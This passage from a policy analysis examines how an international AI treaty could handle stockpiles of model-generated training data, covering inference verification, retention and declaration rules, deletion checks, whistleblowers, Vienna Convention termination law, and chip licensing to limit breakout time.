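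Inspectors can check inference by repeating some of it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes a procedure in which the operator records each exchange with a model and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered it. The inspectors then choose some records at random and run the same model again on the same inputs. If the outputs match, the declared model produced them. The operator cannot alter its records afterwards, because it must submit the fingerprints before it knows which records the inspectors will choose. If 1% of the records were false, a check of 500 would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one.

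Such checks are good evidence that the chips were not secretly training a model. They do not show whether the operator kept the output, or why, because copying text does not require AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks: confirming that models and outputs were generated as declared, confirming that declared models, data and code have the required properties, accounting for the use of known data centres, and ruling out hidden ones. All four concern computation on thousands of chips over several months, so a party could pass every check and still have a complete stockpile.

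Limits on network speed would not help either. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured traffic between two machines with two AI chips each. Training sent about one gigabyte a second between them, and inference about 10 kilobytes. They suggest a cap of 1 to 10 megabits a second, which would block training but allow inference. In the earlier example of 10,000 H100s, each chip generated about 500 tokens a second. At two bytes per token, a group of 72 would send out about 0.6 megabits a second, so a party could fill its stockpile at full speed without reaching the cap.

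Two other methods that Harack and colleagues describe come closer to addressing the problem. Verified hardware could show that nobody made extra copies of an exchange between a customer and a model, for example by sending the only copy to a record that the operator and the inspectors had both encrypted. But the customer must still receive a readable answer, so a company could open an account with its own service and save the replies.

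Fingerprints of all outputs could also help inspectors recognise a text later, perhaps even after someone had changed it slightly. This would require a searchable database of everything the models had written, which would itself be an enormous stockpile unless it held only fingerprints.

### Six possible obligations

A treaty could regulate stored data in at least six ways.

| Obligation | What it forbids | How inspectors might find a breach | Cost to ordinary users | What is left after withdrawal |
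|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by purpose | Keeping output in order to train a forbidden model | Leaked plans, defectors | Low | The whole store |
| Retention limit | Keeping output beyond a set time | Audits of declared storage | High | Recent output, possibly a full store |
| Declaration | Keeping a large store secret | Chip records, whistleblowers | Moderate | The store, but other parties know of it |
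| Limit on bulk generation | Producing training material above a quota | Checks on declared inference | Moderate to high | A smaller store |
| Inspection of data for permitted runs | Training on undisclosed or unapproved data | Review before each run | Low | The store, but other parties know what the owner has used |
| Deletion on withdrawal | Taking the store out of the agreement | Checks on known devices | Low | Any hidden copy |

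A ban on stockpiling data for a prohibited purpose, modeled on the chemical and biological weapons treaties, would be the simplest obligation to add. Like those treaties, it would matter mainly after a leak or a defector revealed the purpose. It would not cover ordinary logs that a company put to a new use after the agreement ended.

Retention limits would restrict a large fleet's stockpile only if they were very short. If operators had to delete all output after 90 days, a party with 10,000 H100s could still lawfully hold the entire 10-trillion-token dataset of the earlier example at any time, because it could generate that much in 23 days. A party with 1,000 chips could hold 38% of it. Keeping the larger fleet to a tenth of the dataset would require a limit of about two days, which is too short for a company to investigate most complaints or send a monthly bill.

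A declaration rule needs a threshold, and a good one is hard to find. A service with 10,000 H100s would generate about 64 billion tokens a day at the throughput SemiAnalysis measured when each user had to receive 50 tokens a second. If it kept everything, it would pass a threshold of one trillion tokens in 16 days. A store of one million long solutions to hard problems contains only 10 billion tokens, a hundredth of that threshold. The rule would therefore cover the logs of every large chatbot company but miss some of the most valuable data.

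Requiring declarations would still help expose secret stockpiles, because hiding one would make the party's declaration false, and Article X of the draft protects people who report false declarations. Without that requirement, a secret stockpile breaks no rule, so an employee who knows about it has no violation to report. Honest declarations would also help other parties estimate breakout times.

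A party can collect correct solutions by having a model attempt the same task many times, and a limit on bulk generation could target these repeated attempts. But people also ask a model the same question many times to get a more reliable answer. Article VII allows the technical body to slow the chips down instead, but this would slow every customer's work. Small clusters would escape the limit. Anyone may keep sixteen H100s without monitoring, and these could generate a dataset the size of Hugging Face's FinePhrase in 38 days.

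Developers might also build the limit into the models. Scher and Thiergart suggest training AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. In 2024, they thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the models of that time. However, a model cannot determine from a mathematics problem whether its answer will go to a customer or into a stockpile. Models that anyone can already download would not have the safeguard.

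Inspecting the data for permitted runs is the most practical of the six, because Article IV already provides for it. Inspection would make it harder for a party to improve its models in steps with stockpiled data, and would show the other parties how good some of that data was. Its main weakness is that useful fine-tuning runs can fall below the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP. The parties could lower the threshold to 10²¹ FLOP, but sixteen unmonitored H100s could reach that in about 18 hours.

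Inspectors may also have trouble judging the data they see. Harack and colleagues doubt that a person could learn much from the largest datasets beyond what automated tools had already found. A party could reword model-generated text before submitting it, and the inspectors' tools might then fail to recognise it.

### Why nobody can prove deletion

Inspectors can check that a device holds no stockpiled data by filling its memory with random numbers and asking for all of them back. If the device returns every number, it has no room left for anything else. But the test works only on devices the inspectors know about. Ten trillion tokens fit on a few hard drives, and nobody can test every drive a state might own.

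Deletion would be more credible if controls had been in place when the model wrote the data. The operator could immediately encrypt all saved output, using one key of its own and one held by the inspectors. If the inspectors later destroyed their key, every copy would become unreadable, including any they had never found. Harack and colleagues describe this kind of joint encryption mainly as a way to control copies of models. They warn that someone could save encrypted files and wait for a quantum computer able to decrypt them. Newer encryption methods should resist this, but Harack and colleagues note that the most common ones do not.

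Joint encryption could work for rollouts that never leave a sealed data centre, but not for text that customers read. Even a small leak would matter. A party that kept 1% of 10 trillion tokens in readable form would have 100 billion tokens, enough for ten million long solutions, compared with 1.2 million in the OpenThoughts dataset.

A deletion rule would be most valuable in an agreement that also destroyed the weights of the best models, but it would come too late for much of their output. The encryption would protect only what the models wrote after it began, not the answers customers already hold.

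### Logs, whistleblowers and penalties

Although inspectors cannot prove that a store is gone, they can make a secret one riskier to keep. Under compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart call it, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors check the register and work out whether there is enough unexplained chip time for a forbidden training run. A similar register could record how many tokens each model had written and for whom. If customers accounted for only 70% of the output, the operator would have to explain the rest. This register would be better at detecting a large, deliberate programme than at detecting a store made from customers' own conversations.

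Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can make refusing to cooperate a breach in itself. A treaty could also treat missing or altered logs as a breach. Inspectors could then establish a violation without finding the missing data.

Whistleblowers could help where records fail. The draft overrides confidentiality agreements that would prevent protected reports, and requires parties to offer asylum to the people who make them. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes relatively simple to set up but think they may not work, because much depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose, as an illustration, that each person who knew about a stockpile had a 1% chance of reporting it in any year. Over five years, the chance that at least one would do so is 63% with 20 people and 22% with five. Whistleblowers are therefore less likely to expose a data stockpile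 than a secret data centre, because a few engineers can copy a dataset, while a data centre needs builders, electricians and operators.

Harack and colleagues show how several imperfect checks can reinforce each other. If a violator has a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another, it has only a 1% chance of evading both, provided the checks are independent. Logs and whistleblowers would not be fully independent checks on a data stockpile, because the engineers who could falsify the logs might be the only people who knew about the stockpile.

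The most suitable penalty in the draft is an order to give up AI hardware. Inspectors can count chips, and losing them directly lengthens the violator's breakout time. But the Executive Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a ruling against itself. Each could also block a surprise inspection of its own sites. These two countries have the most capable models, and penalties against either would depend on what the other was willing to do alone.

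### The burden on privacy, science and commerce

One objection to these rules is that they would do much harm for little gain. Researchers keep model output so that others can check their results, and the law requires some companies to keep business records for years. Inspectors who searched these archives would see private conversations and trade secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Even if the rules worked, they might delay a party with 10,000 H100s by only 23 days.

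This argument is convincing against a general limit on retention but weaker against a narrow duty to declare stored data. Such a duty could be limited to large batches that a developer generated for its own use with models trained using more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would report the amount and type of data, not the text. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend confining verification in general to large-scale computing so that smaller activities stay private.

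The gain would be larger if the agreement required parties to destroy or seal model weights. Even then, the rule could cover only those models, and other users could keep their records.

### What the law says when an agreement ends

The Vienna Convention also determines what happens to a party's duties after an agreement ends. China is a party to it. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

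Under Article 70, the end of a treaty releases the parties from performing it further, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Termination does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that the parties created by carrying out the treaty before it ended. The same rule applies between a state that withdraws from a multilateral treaty and the remaining parties. A party that had lawfully stored data could therefore keep it after a lapse, and the expired cap would no longer prevent it from training on the data. A party that had broken a retention rule would still be responsible for that breach, but the breach alone would not make the later training unlawful.

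Article 60 covers serious violations, which it calls material breaches, including violations of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. A material breach does not end the treaty automatically. In a treaty between two states, the injured state may end or suspend all or part of it. In a larger treaty, the other members may do so by unanimous agreement, and in some cases a single member may suspend it.

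Ending the treaty is a poor remedy for breach of a training cap, because it frees both sides to race, which may be what the violator wanted. A partial suspension would be better. For example, it could remove the violator's right to buy chips from other members while keeping the violator's own limits in force. The treaty would also need to specify which data violations were serious enough to justify suspension, since a late deletion would hardly count as a material breach by itself.

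Negotiators can write a clause that outlasts the agreement, because Article 70 applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise. The clause might forbid parties, for five years after the agreement ends or they withdraw, to conduct any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP using data generated while it was in force. There are precedents for duties that continue after a state tries to leave. Finke notes that a state cannot complete its withdrawal from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons while it is involved in an armed conflict. Under the MIRI draft, a country that has withdrawn remains subject to action against dangerous AI projects.

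A state might try to escape such a clause by claiming that circumstances have changed. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows this only if the change was unforeseen, affected an essential basis of the parties' consent, and radically transformed the duties still to be performed. Finke thinks the most likely case is that a country outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of overtaking the members. Drafters could weaken this argument by naming that possibility in the treaty, so that nobody could later call it unforeseen, but some governments might then refuse to sign.

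Enforcement would remain difficult. A party with 10,000 H100s and its old models could claim that it generated all its data in the 23 days after the agreement ended. To disprove this, inspectors would need reliable dates for the data, and they would probably have lost their access by then.

Ending the agreement gradually would reduce the problem without any rule on data. Finke envisages raising the training limit in a series of steps. If the limit rose tenfold every six months, for example, the parties would have time to generate new data before each increase, so an old stockpile would give its owner little advantage. Inspections could also continue until the last step.

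### Setting limits as if a stockpile exists

The alternative is to leave stored data unrestricted, assume that every party has all the data it needs, and set the other limits accordingly. In the earlier example, this means planning for a breakout time of 198 days instead of 221 for a party with 10,000 H100s.

Negotiators could win back the 23 days by reducing the number of chips, but this would be expensive. A stockpile removes 57% of the chip time needed for generation and training, so restoring the original breakout time would require cutting the fleet by 57%, to about 4,300 chips. A longer notice period would make up the 23 days at much lower cost.

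The notice periods already proposed are long enough that data stored before giving notice would save a party no time, unless it broke the agreement and began training before the notice period ended. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice. Finke recommends four months, which is shorter than the notice in most of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites. In four months, a party with 10,000 H100s that kept running its models could generate the whole dataset five times over.

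A power to disable chips would protect against that. Suppose large clusters stopped working unless the other side regularly renewed their licences. With 10,000 H100s, generating the data and completing the main training run takes 41 days, but a party with a finished stockpile needs only 17.5 days and could train the model before a 30-day licence ran out. Negotiators who assumed a stockpile would choose a licence of two weeks or less. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, they would need to require daily renewal.

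The MIRI draft allows remote deactivation but does not require it. Its commentary suggests switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, licences that several parties must renew, or data centres in third countries. The necessary technology is not ready. Scher and colleagues expect that developing chip controls secure enough for rival states would take two to five years, and that adding them to existing chips might then take another year or two.

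Even good controls could fail once a state had decided to leave. Harack and colleagues stress that a government can always seize a site on its own territory, and that no hardware control is certain to survive unrestricted access by a capable state. Safeguards against the abuse of enforcement powers can also slow enforcement. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, but if the withdrawing state were one of those parties, it could veto the shutdown of its own chips.

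Plan A, for example, is built around chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would move nearly all their chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", and each country could send auditors to inspect the other's sites. Auditors in chip factories would make sure new chips went there too.

Notice periods and licences cannot control chips that inspectors have not found, so inspectors should assume that a stockpile exists and look for smaller clusters. About 430 hidden H100s with a finished stockpile could complete the same work as quickly as 1,000 without one. If negotiators would tolerate at most 1,000 hidden chips, inspectors would need to be able to find clusters of about 430. Finding these smaller clusters would also protect against a party that had stored nothing but supplied its hidden chips with new data from its declared ones, which a rule on storage would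 not prevent.
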